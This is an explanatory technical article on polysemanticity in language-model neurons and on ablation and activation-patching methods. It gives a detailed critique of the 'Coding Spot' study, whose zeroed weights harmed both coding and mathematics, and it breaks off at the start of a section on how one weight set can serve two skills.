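# Why one set of weights in a language model can serve several skills: polysemanticity, superposition and shared computation

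## Weights, neurons and how researchers test what they do

A large language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. In *Exploring Coding Spot*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) selected a tiny fraction of these weights that seemed important for writing computer programs. When they set those weights to zero, the model's scores on both programming and school mathematics collapsed.

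The researchers took this as a sign that the set of weights is polysemantic, meaning that it serves several unrelated functions. The result has other possible explanations. Programming and mathematics may both use the same operation, such as adding two numbers, or the weights may matter to nearly everything the model does. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what a weight contributes to a computation and what researchers can learn by switching off part of the network.

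### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the model runs once for each token of an answer. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit real text, and the weights then stay fixed. The values that the network computes on the way to its scores, called activations, vary with the input.

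For each token the model keeps one vector, a list of $d$ numbers. In the smallest model that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, with about eight billion weights, $d$ is 4,096. The vector starts out as a code for the token alone, and 32 layers then add to it in turn. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name "residual stream" for this running total. Each layer has two blocks, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its work as two additions:

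$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

The equations leave out a rescaling step before each block. Attention moves information between positions. In the prompt "23 + 45 =", it can bring information about the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, where the model has to produce the answer. The MLP block then works on the vector at each position separately. Each block only adds to the vector, so the vector after the last layer is the starting code plus 64 contributions, two per layer. What layer 3 adds is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it, so many later components can use the output of a single early one.

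MLP blocks account for about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, by the count of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They also showed how to take such a block apart. Leaving out constant terms, its output $y$ for an input vector $x$ is a sum over neurons:

$$y = \sum_i H_i V_i, \qquad H_i = \sigma(x \cdot K_i)$$

Neuron $i$ has a key vector $K_i$ and a value vector $V_i$, each with $d$ entries. The dot product $x \cdot K_i$ measures how well the input $x$ matches the key. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to this dot product. The simplest choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation $H_i$. The neuron multiplies its value vector by $H_i$ and adds the product to the residual stream.

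A block with $d = 3$ and two neurons is small enough to compute by hand. Let $x = (2, 1, 0)$. Neuron 1 has the key $(3, -1, 0)$ and the value $(0, 0, 1)$. The dot product of its key with $x$ is $6 - 1 = 5$, so it adds $(0, 0, 5)$. Neuron 2 has the key $(-1, 0, 4)$. Its dot product is $-2$, which ReLU makes zero, so the neuron adds nothing, whatever its value vector is. The residual stream goes from $(2, 1, 0)$ to $(2, 1, 5)$.

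Geva and colleagues tested whether keys match patterns that people can recognise. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in layer 16 activated most on text about television shows, and one in layer 6 activated most on military text ending in "base" or "bases". The evidence that values predict the next word is weaker. If a value vector is such a prediction, its top word should match the word that followed the neuron's strongest fragment. This happened for up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, which is far above chance, but hardly at all in the lower layers. A layer's output also usually combines the effects of many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50%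 of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it.

Llama models use a gated version of the MLP block, which *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) writes out in full. A neuron there has two input vectors, $G_i$ and $U_i$, in place of one key, and its activation is

$$H_i = \text{SiLU}(x \cdot G_i)\,(x \cdot U_i)$$

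where SiLU is a smoothed ReLU. The sum $y = \sum_i H_i V_i$ stays the same. One difference matters in practice: a gated activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron then adds the opposite of its value vector.

### A weight, a neuron, a direction and a scattered set

Claims about what "part" of a network does may concern any of four quite different objects.

A weight is one learned number, such as the 3 at the start of neuron 1's key, and is hard to interpret on its own. If an experimenter sets that 3 to zero, the dot product in the example drops from 5 to $-1$ and the neuron does not activate. Zeroing the $-1$ next to it instead raises the activation from 5 to 6, so deleting a weight does not always weaken its neuron. Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's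 behaviour. The rotation would change the individual entries of keys and values, so a single entry has meaning only relative to a coordinate system that could have been different.

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block, together with the weights that feed it and the weights it writes with. The rotation does not change a neuron's activation, because $x$ and $K_i$ rotate together and their dot product stays the same. Neurons are also natural units because, as Barez and colleagues explain, the function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron's value separately. This makes the neuron axes special, unlike the axes of the residual stream. The eight-billion-weight Llama model has 14,336 neurons in each layer, or 458,752 in all. Each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 entries, or 12,288 weights, so together the neurons hold about 5.6 billion of the model's eight billion weights.

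A direction is a fixed mixture of coordinates in the space of activations. For example, the strength of $x = (2, 1, 0)$ along the direction $\phi = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ is $\phi \cdot x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. A neuron's key and value are also directions, and the neuron reads along its key and writes along its value. But a direction in the residual stream has no weights of its own. Dozens of neurons and attention heads in different layers may write along it, and researchers remove it by replacing the activations $h$ with $h - (\phi \cdot h)\phi$ while the model runs.

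Directions matter because researchers usually look for features in them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being Python code. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the property, and that changing the activation change the model's behaviour accordingly. A direction that is strongly active on every Python file but has no effect on the output when suppressed would meet only the first condition. The idea that features are directions is a working hypothesis with a good deal of support, but it has known counterexamples, including features that form curved surfaces. Finding one direction for a property also does not rule out others.

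The fourth object is a set of weights picked from all over the network. Kim and colleagues chose such a set by scoring every weight and taking the highest, a procedure that does nothing to keep the chosen weights together. Their smallest set was 0.0025% of the model, or about 200,000 of its eight billion weights. That many weights would fill sixteen whole neurons, but spread one to a neuron, they could touch more than two-fifths of the neurons in the model. An experiment on such a set is therefore a poor guide to any single neuron, and evidence that a neuron has several uses does not show that the set does.

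### Switching parts off and swapping their values

Looking at what activates a neuron shows only a correlation. To learn whether the network uses the neuron, researchers intervene on it. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means disabling a component and seeing what the network does worse without it.

The prompt "23 + 45 =" will do as a test case. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, chose Llama 3 models for their study of arithmetic because these models have a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. The answer, 68, is one token, and its probability at the equals sign shows how well the model is doing. Suppose that it is 0.80, and that some neuron has an activation of 4.0 at that position. (The figures are invented.)

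Zero ablation changes the neuron's activation from 4.0 to 0, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. If the probability of 68 then falls to 0.30, the model depended on the neuron's output, but perhaps not on any information in it about 23 and 45. If the neuron's activation is around 3.5 on every addition prompt, the later layers have learned to work with a residual stream that always contains about 3.5 times the neuron's value vector. Zero ablation removes that contribution and gives those layers an input unlike the ones in training, which may be enough to make them fail.

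Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the neuron's value with its average, 3.5, instead of 0. This removes only the 0.5 above average that is specific to this sum. If the probability of 68 still drops, the neuron carried information about these particular numbers. Naganna and colleagues computed a separate average for each token position, counting back from the last token, using pairs of numbers that they kept out of the evaluation. The choice of prompts to average over determines what the method can detect. If a neuron marks the text as addition by taking the same value on every addition prompt, averaging over addition prompts leaves that value unchanged, so the ablation has no effect. Averaging over ordinary prose instead would remove the mark.

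Kim and colleagues set weights to zero, a method called zero ablation. This change applies to every input and every token of the answer, whereas setting an activation affects one chosen position. They acknowledge that values other than zero might have led to different behaviour.

Activation patching overwrites activations in one run of a model with activations stored from a run on a different input. Its other names include "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The method takes three passes (*PatchLens*, 2026). To test a neuron, a researcher can first run the model on "31 + 16 =" (answer 47) and store the neuron's activation at the equals sign. The researcher then runs the model on "23 + 45 =" (answer 68) without changing anything, and finally runs it on "23 + 45 =" again with the stored activation in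 place of the neuron's own. If the probability of 68 falls and the probability of 47 rises, the neuron carries some of the information that separates the two sums.

A single formula from Barez and colleagues covers all of these interventions. For a component $S$ and an input $x$, the effect is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))$$

Here $f$ is the model, $M$ is a measure of success such as the score of the right answer, and $\tilde h$ is the value the experimenter puts in, which can be zero, an average, or an activation from another run.

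The choice of $M$ can skew the result. Naganna and colleagues rank neurons by the average of two relative changes, the rise in probability of the other prompt's answer and the fall in probability of the right one. Suppose patching lowers the probability of the right answer, 68, from 0.80 to 0.50 and raises that of the other prompt's answer, 47, from 0.01 to 0.03. Their formula divides the rise by the old probability, $0.02/0.01 = 2$, and the fall by the new one, $0.30/0.50 = 0.6$. The average is $(2 + 0.6)/2 = 1.3$. The 2-percentage-point gain for the wrong answer therefore counts more than three times as much as the 30-point loss for the right one.

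Patching every neuron in this way takes a lot of compute, since each needs its own run on each prompt. Naganna and colleagues therefore first estimated each neuron's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient (how steeply $M$ responds to a small change in that activation). They then patched only the 2,000 most promising neurons in each layer they studied.

Patching a neuron may have no effect even when the model depends on it. Both prompts above add two-digit numbers, so patching a neuron that does the same thing for each will change nothing. If two neurons carry the same information, patching or ablating only one may change very little. Ablating a component also tests only whether the model needs it. To test whether a group of neurons is enough for a task, an experimenter ablates everything else, as Naganna and colleagues did in the later layers of their models.

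### What HumanEval and GSM8K measure

A one-token sum is a narrow target. For whole skills, Kim and colleagues relied on public benchmarks, HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for mathematics.

HumanEval gives the model the first line of a Python function and an English description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs the finished program against a set of tests. A program that fails any test counts as a failure. GSM8K consists of school math word problems, such as calculating how much money a shop took from selling boxes of pencils, some at a discount. The arithmetic is easy, but each problem takes several steps. Models usually write out these steps before the final number, but the score depends only on that number.

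Tests of programming and calculation have much in common. Both describe the task in English, and a model that misreads the description fails before it begins to program or calculate. Both also require a long, well-ordered answer. A program needs matching brackets, correct indentation and consistent variable names. In a worked solution, the model has to keep track of which quantity it has just computed and finish with a definite number. A model that repeats one word endlessly will score zero on both tests, even if every weight involved in adding numbers is intact.

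Long answers make the programming and mathematics tests sensitive to slight damage of any kind. Suppose an ablation gives each token of the answer an independent 2% chance of being a fatal mistake. A 100-token answer then has a $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, chance of containing no fatal mistake, so a model that had solved every problem would fail about seven out of eight. On problems like "23 + 45 =", where the answer is a single token, the same damage would lower its accuracy only from 100% to 98%.

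## What makes a neuron polysemantic

Kim and colleagues used the word "polysemantic" for some 200,000 weights scattered across a model, but the word comes from research on single neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one. The best-known early example of a polysemantic neuron, also described in *Zoom In*, is in the image classifier InceptionV1. It fires (has a large activation) on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

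### From image classifiers to language models

Olah and colleagues tested whether a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars was detecting a feature they share, such as two round, shiny objects side by side. They had a computer adjust an image's pixels to raise the neuron's activation. If the neuron responded to one common shape, the image should have shown that shape, but it showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

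Olah and colleagues call a neuron "multifaceted" if it responds to several things, and "polysemantic" only if those things are unrelated. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and some neurons in a later layer respond to both. These later neurons are multifaceted but not polysemantic, because the two cases are related. Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them connects 25 pairs of meanings.

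Students who examined 160 language-model neurons for Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, though some of these patterns may have been related. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of what each of the 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model fired on. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from the description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. According to the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, reported that more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8.

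The other 98% of neurons are not all polysemantic. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron may represent a single concept for which people have no word, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than humans did.

High scores were unreliable too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions, by its count, had scored at least 0.8. Only 64% of the test phrases that fitted a neuron's description made it fire, and only 50% of the phrases that made it fire fitted the description. One neuron, described as responding to four-digit years, fired on "1959" but not on "2003", and also fired in a sentence about revamping a website. The original scoring had missed such errors because it used only ten text excerpts per neuron, five of them chosen because they activated it strongly.

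More recent work finds more order among neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as a long list of rarely active features. Neurons gave an equally compact account of the model's behaviour, and about 100 of them were enough to control whether verbs agreed with their subjects. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that matter together on many prompts. One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On 10.3% of the prompts set aside for testing, a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for what at least one layer contributed, so most prompts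 remain unexplained. The paper also cites a proposal by Cammarata (2026) that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. If that is right, GPT-4's failures in 2023 are weak evidence of how many neurons are really polysemantic.

### When two things count as unrelated

In their formal definition, Barez and colleagues require two "distinct" concepts rather than "unrelated" ones. Taken literally, this is too easy to satisfy. A dog head facing left and one facing right are distinct concepts, so the dog-head neuron would count as polysemantic. Requiring "unrelated" concepts excludes that neuron, but then someone has to judge which concepts are related. Almost any two things share some property, and an inventive observer can usually find it.

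A better test of a proposed meaning is whether it predicts what the neuron does on new inputs. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on unrelated things such as poetry and dice. But a printed poem and a die both show small dark marks on a pale surface. If such a neuron detects those marks, it should also fire on dominoes and sheet music. If it fires only on poems and dice, the proposed meaning is wrong and the neuron has two meanings.

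A neuron that fires on numerals in both programs and equations raises a different problem. Suppose that it has these activations (the figures are invented):

| Token | Where it appears | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | a program: `range(7)` | 4.1 |
| 7 | an equation: x + 7 = 12 | 4.0 |
| 7 | a history book: "on 7 May" | 3.9 |
| print | a program | 0.0 |
| therefore | a mathematical proof | 0.0 |

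Suppose a neuron fires on numerals in a program, an equation and a historical date, but not on two other inputs that contain no numerals. If we sort the inputs by subject, the neuron seems polysemantic because it fires in programming, mathematics and history. If we sort them by token, it has a single meaning, "numerals". This is the better description because it also predicts the two inputs on which the neuron doesn't fire. If the neuron had not fired on the date, "numerals in formal notation" would have fitted better. An experimenter who tested the neuron only on programs and equations could not tell these two descriptions apart. The same difficulty arises with neurons that help to add numbers in several kinds of text.

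*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives a mathematical example of the same ambiguity. A small network can learn to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ by using the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

A neuron can respond to the sum $x+y$ of two quantities. If we vary only one of them, the neuron fires when that quantity is large. Anyone who thinks of $x$ and $y$ as the natural quantities will therefore say that the neuron has two meanings, although it computes a single sum.

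Automatic descriptions vary in the same way. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of the insides of language models, lists two for one GPT-2 neuron. GPT-4-turbo described it as firing on names of people or places, while GPT-5 described it as firing on mentions of a particular basketball player and on runs of repeated numerals. The neuron is monosemantic under the first description and polysemantic under the second, and the site gives no score for either.

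### One word with two meanings

A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about lending and in texts about rivers may simply detect the word, though it looks polysemantic to an observer who thinks in terms of meanings. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much of the apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from words with several senses. They tested nine transformers, ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, on sentences containing 407 nouns and verbs. Each word had at least two clearly different senses, and human annotators had labelled the sense used in each sentence.

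They paired sentences in four ways and compared the MLP activations at the word in question:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

In every model, activations were more alike for one word with two meanings than for two words with one meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the shared word and 0.076 for the shared meaning. To compare the two influences, Ait Hou and Hwa defined a ratio:

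$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\text{same word only} - \text{same meaning only}}{\text{both the same} - \text{neither the same}}$$

Each term is an average similarity. Suppose that sharing a word adds $w$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds $m$, whatever else the sentences share. Then the ratio equals $(w-m)/(w+m)$. It is zero when word and meaning matter equally, and 0.5 when the word matters three times as much. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word went from mattering about 6.7 times as much as the meaning to about 1.8 times as much. LLaMA-2-70B averaged 0.45 across its layers, or about 2.6 times as much.

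GPT-2 and the Llama models process text from left to right, so some of this overlap is unavoidable. In "The bank was steep", they process "bank" before "steep", so their neurons cannot yet reflect which meaning the writer intended. BERT, which processes the whole sentence at once, separated the two senses more strongly in its later layers, and its ratio fell as low as 0.21.

Ait Hou and Hwa's calculation assumes that the effects of word and meaning are additive, and they found that any departure from this was below 0.04 in every model. That is small compared with the gap of 0.119 between the shared-word and shared-meaning conditions in GPT-2, but it could be nearly as large as the gap of 0.041 in LLaMA-2-70B, so the ratio for the larger model is rough. The order of the two conditions does not depend on the assumption. Word frequency had little to do with the results. Only 251 of the 407 words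 had a usable synonym, but the other words behaved much the same on the comparisons that needed no synonym. The sentences came from a 1960s corpus, but the pattern reappeared in three of the models with Wikipedia text.

Another control is less convincing. A model's starting code for a token already identifies the word, so neurons might inherit the overlap from it. Ait Hou and Hwa computed the same ratio for the starting codes and found values between 0.71 and 0.89. The ratio in the first MLP layer was higher than in the starting codes for the six left-to-right models they compared, though only slightly for GPT-2 (0.74 against 0.71), and lower for BERT and a similar model, ELECTRA. In later layers, the ratio fell below that of the starting codes in all the models for which they list it. These results fit a simpler explanation, in which the network starts with the word's identity and gradually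 adds information about its meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for neurons in GPT-2 that reliably recognise a particular word, selecting them by the word's identity alone, not its senses. About 67% of these neurons responded almost equally to both senses of the word, and only 0.1% strongly preferred one. A neuron that responds almost equally to both senses has a single meaning, which is the word's spelling.

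How much polysemanticity shared words explain depends on the measure. Among neurons that standard measures flag as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word. But this figure applies only to text about ambiguous words, where shared words are common by design. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the polysemanticity scores of GPT-2's neurons, they reclassified between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons. They consider this a low estimate because the correction covered only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word.

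They found similar mixing in sparse autoencoders, where between 18% and 36% of the features active on an ambiguous word did not distinguish its senses. One such feature responded equally to both senses of 232 different words, which they took as a sign that it represents word forms. But it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it may carry little information about any particular word, which would make the count weaker evidence of mixing.

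### What makes a neuron fire and what its firing causes

Barez and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron as one that fires strongly on two concepts and whose activation, when changed, affects the model's behaviour on both. Most studies of neurons don't test the second condition. A neuron's key determines what makes it fire, and its value vector determines what it adds to the residual stream, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

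A neuron with one trigger can have several uses. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. Later layers might use its output to capitalize the next word or to count sentences. A description such as "full stops" fits either use because it specifies only the input.

Neurons that respond to varied text can also have a single effect. Shilov and colleagues found a pair of neurons in layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B that lower the probability of the word "fractions". The pair matters on prompts such as "we could conceivably give", which has no obvious connection with fractions. Removing the two neurons raised the probability of "fractions" as the next word from 0.21 to 0.74. Someone who looked only at such prompts might struggle to find a common subject.

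Some neurons appear to have a clear trigger but no measurable effect. Huang and colleagues proposed testing a neuron described as responding to years by activation patching between prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and the same prompt with a different year. In tests of this kind, they found no evidence that the neurons they studied had the causal roles suggested by their descriptions. Those neurons could still have an effect, because several neurons may perform the same function. When Shilov and colleagues removed one of the six neurons involved in predicting "an", almost nothing changed, but removing several at once often disrupted the prediction.

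Neurons that respond to both senses of words like "bank" meet only part of the definition, because removing them barely affects the model's predictions for either sense. Ait Hou and Hwa used mean ablation to remove matched groups of 142 neurons from GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well. Removing the neurons that responded equally to both senses changed perplexity by $-0.07$ on sentences with one sense and by $+0.17$ on sentences with the other.

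Removing neurons that preferred one sense raised perplexity more on sentences with that sense than on other sentences, but the results were uneven. For one group of senses, perplexity rose by 2.62 on the matching sentences and by 0.10 on the others. For the other group, it rose by only 0.55 on the matching sentences, while removing randomly chosen neurons lowered it by 0.64 on the same sentences, so random variation is as large as the effect in this group.

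The numeral neuron from the table could likewise satisfy one condition and fail the other. Each time it fires, it adds the same value vector to the residual stream. Later layers might use that vector to predict a closing bracket in a program and to work out the answer in an equation, or they might ignore it in one of the two. The activations in the table would be the same either way, so they don't establish that the neuron serves both programming and mathematics.

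### Whether stronger models mix less

If mixing is partly a sign of a weak or small model, it should lessen as models improve. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, tested this for factual knowledge in 20 open models. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions on each of 525 topics from Wikipedia, such as historical figures and events. For each topic they found the neurons whose activations differed most between questions on that topic and questions on other topics. They then set those neurons' activations to zero and computed a specialization score:

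$$\text{PSS} = \frac{|\text{accuracy on other topics} - \text{accuracy on the topic}|}{\text{accuracy before the ablation}}$$

Both accuracies in the numerator are measured after the ablation. Suppose a model initially answers 80% of questions correctly. After the ablation, it correctly answers 56% of questions about Harry Potter and 72% of questions on other topics. Its score is then $(0.72 - 0.56)/0.80 = 0.20$. A score near zero means that the ablation harmed performance on the chosen topic no more than on the others.

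Models that answered more questions correctly had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.92. In the Qwen1.5 family, the score rose from 0.019 at half a billion parameters to 0.184 at 14 billion. The score also rose late in the training of OLMo 2, a seven-billion-parameter model, and was higher for popular topics than for obscure ones.

The measure itself produces part of this trend. A model that can't answer questions about a topic has no topic-specific ability to lose, so its score must be low however its neurons are organised. This may explain the low scores for obscure topics and early stages of training. It does not obviously explain the difference between the two smallest Qwen1.5 models, which both answered 61% of questions correctly but scored 0.019 and 0.044, although the margins of error on those scores overlap.

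Hong and colleagues also tried to show that specialization improves performance. They trained LLaMA2-7B further on ten popular topics. Accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.67 when they adjusted only the most active neurons, but only to 0.63 when they adjusted every MLP neuron. For Qwen2-7B, accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.77 with the most active neurons and to 0.73 with every MLP neuron, but the model's specialization score rose only from 0.124 to 0.133, well within the 0.03 margin of error. Training the most active neurons seems to help, but the experiment does not establish that greater specialization is the reason.

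The score also describes very large groups of neurons, because Hong and colleagues averaged it over ablations of between 10% and 50% of the neurons in every layer after the fifth. In a model the size of the smallest Llama 3, even 10% is almost 39,000 neurons. Each of them could respond to several unrelated topics even if the group as a whole mattered more to one. Knowing about Harry Potter is also much narrower than being able to program, so the results don't show whether stronger models also separate programming from mathematics more.

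## What it means for one set of weights to serve coding and mathematics

Kim and colleagues looked for a part of the model that handles programming and little else. They named it the "Coding Spot", by analogy with brain regions such as Broca's area, which specialises in language. If programming were separate from a model's other abilities, removing these weights should ruin its programming and leave those other abilities largely intact. Removing them ruined both its programming and its mathematics.

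### Choosing weights by their effect on code

The study covered three instruction-following models from the Llama family: CodeLlama 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Kim and colleagues trained each one further on programs in ten languages, among them Java, Rust and Bash but not Python. They first stripped the data of everything except code, so that explanations in English would not lead them to weights for following instructions or for general reasoning. They then gave every weight $w$ an importance score, which estimates how much the model's handling of code depends on it:

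$$\text{importance}(w) = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right| \times |w|$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the programs, and $\partial L/\partial w$ is its gradient with respect to the weight. Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-w$, so the loss changes by roughly $-w \cdot \partial L/\partial w$. The importance score is the size of that change. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, as does a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.2.

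This estimate works best for a small change to a single weight, whereas zeroing 200,000 weights at once is a large change. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so a weight whose removal would improve the model's predictions can rank as high as one whose removal would harm them.

A more serious problem is that the score is computed only on code. A high score means that predicting programs depends on the weight, but predicting a recipe or a proof may depend on it just as much. Removing English from the data does not solve this, because a weight that helps with every kind of text also helps with code and still scores highly.

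HumanEval's problems are in Python, the language missing from the training data. If removing the chosen weights lowers the HumanEval score, those weights must do something useful beyond the ten languages. They could handle something that all programming languages share, or something that programs share with other text.

### What the model lost

The preprint of December 2024 gives these results for Llama 3.1 8B after the smallest cut, 0.0025% of the weights:

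| Benchmark | Before | After | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 97.56 | 20.12 | 79% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.72 | 2.35 | 97% |

The model went from solving 160 of HumanEval's 164 problems to solving 33, and from 1,012 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems to 31. The other two models also lost a larger share of their mathematics performance than of their coding performance, so by these figures the set could equally be called a "mathematics spot".

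Kim and colleagues describe the set of weights as a specialised region for programming, but they also explain the damage to mathematics by calling the set polysemantic. In their abstract, they claim that removing the set affects programming while "largely preserving non-coding functionalities", which is hard to reconcile with a 97% loss in mathematics. They repeat the claim word for word in the abstract of the final version, published in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL (a venue for research on language processing). In a summary of that version, they mention control tasks for checking that other abilities survive, but no comparison with randomly chosen weights.

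The HumanEval baseline of 97.56 for Llama 3.1 8B is suspiciously high. Meta, which built the model, reports 72.6 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The gap is wider for CodeLlama 7B. Kim and colleagues start from 87.20, but *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reports 34.8 when the model has one attempt at each problem, 64.3 when any of ten attempts may pass, and 88.1 when any of a hundred may pass. Kim and colleagues do not state their scoring rule, but their baselines look like scores from many attempts. Their GSM8K baseline is not inflated in this way, as Meta's own figure is 84.5.

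The number of attempts matters because extra attempts can hide damage. The usual name for such a score is pass@$k$, where $k$ is the number of attempts. *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) gives a formula which, for a model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, reduces to

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose Kim and colleagues allowed ten attempts at each problem, and all the problems are equally hard. A drop in score from 97.56 to 20.12 then means the probability of success on each attempt fell from 0.31 to 0.022. The per-attempt success rate in programming therefore fell by 93%, much closer to the 97% loss in mathematics. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the exact figure would differ, but the extra loss in mathematics may be largely an effect of scoring. The study's main difficulty remains, since under either scoring rule the set Kim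 and colleagues chose for programming matters about as much for mathematics.

### A score for specialisation

To measure how specialised a set is, Kim and colleagues defined a monosemanticity score:

$$\text{monosemanticity} = \frac{\text{drop in coding}}{1 + \text{average drop on general tasks}}$$

The 1 keeps the denominator from being zero when the general tasks are unharmed. A set that ruined only programming would get a high score. The general tasks include GSM8K and four tests of knowledge and common sense. MMLU consists of exam questions. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a short text, WinoGrande tests whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to, and TruthfulQA tests whether its answers are true.

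The result depends on the unit. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score comes out as follows when the drops are in percentage points and when they are in fractions:

| Weights removed | Score in percentage points | Score in fractions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025% | 2.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.25% | 2.60 | 0.71 |

The smaller set looks more specialised when the drops are measured in percentage points, but the larger set does when they are measured in fractions, because the score's denominator adds 1 to the average drop on general tasks. After the small cut, programming dropped by 77.44 points and the general tasks by about 28 on average. Adding 1 to 28 changes little, so the score is close to the ratio of the two drops. In fractions, the general drop is 0.28 and the denominator is 1.28. The denominator can't exceed 2 in this unit, so the score mostly follows the drop in programming, which was greater after the larger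 cut. Both units are equally legitimate, so the score can't settle which set is more specialised.

Averaging also understates the loss in mathematics. Performance on GSM8K, the mathematics task, fell by 74.37 points after the small cut, but this adds only about 15 points to the average because there are five general tasks. If GSM8K were the only general task, the score would be $77.44/(1+74.37) = 1.03$ instead of 2.70. When drops are measured in percentage points, a score near 1 means that the two drops were about equal, so the set is no more specific to programming than to mathematics.

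Multiple-choice tests hide losses in yet another way, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right by guessing. MMLU and HellaSwag offer four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%, and WinoGrande offers two, so guessing earns about 50%. On GSM8K and HumanEval, guessing earns almost nothing. Consider a model that loses every ability it had (the figures are invented):

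| Test | Before | After | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| GSM8K | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| MMLU | 70 | 25 | 45 |
| HellaSwag | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| WinoGrande | 75 | 50 | 25 |

The average drop on the four general tasks is 51.25 points. With points converted to fractions, the monosemanticity score is $0.90/1.5125 = 0.60$. The weights in this example are as unspecialised as weights can be, yet their score is almost the same as the 0.61 of the real set of 0.0025%. Cutting 0.25% of the weights, about 20 million, had a similar result. The model's scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande fell to near chance, but the set still scored 0.71.

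A fairer measure would divide each drop by the largest drop possible. If $b$ is the score before the cut, $a$ the score after it and $c$ the score from guessing, the share of ability lost is

$$\frac{b-a}{b-c}$$

By this formula, a model whose MMLU score falls from 70 to 30 has lost $40/45$, or 89%, of its score above chance, even though a 40-point drop looks moderate. Reporting this share separately for each task would also avoid the averaging.

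### Three ways for a set to serve two skills

We could measure both losses perfectly and still not know what the chosen weights do. Suppose the set had only four weights, A, B, C and D, and removing all four made the model much worse at both programming and mathematics. At least three arrangements would produce this result.

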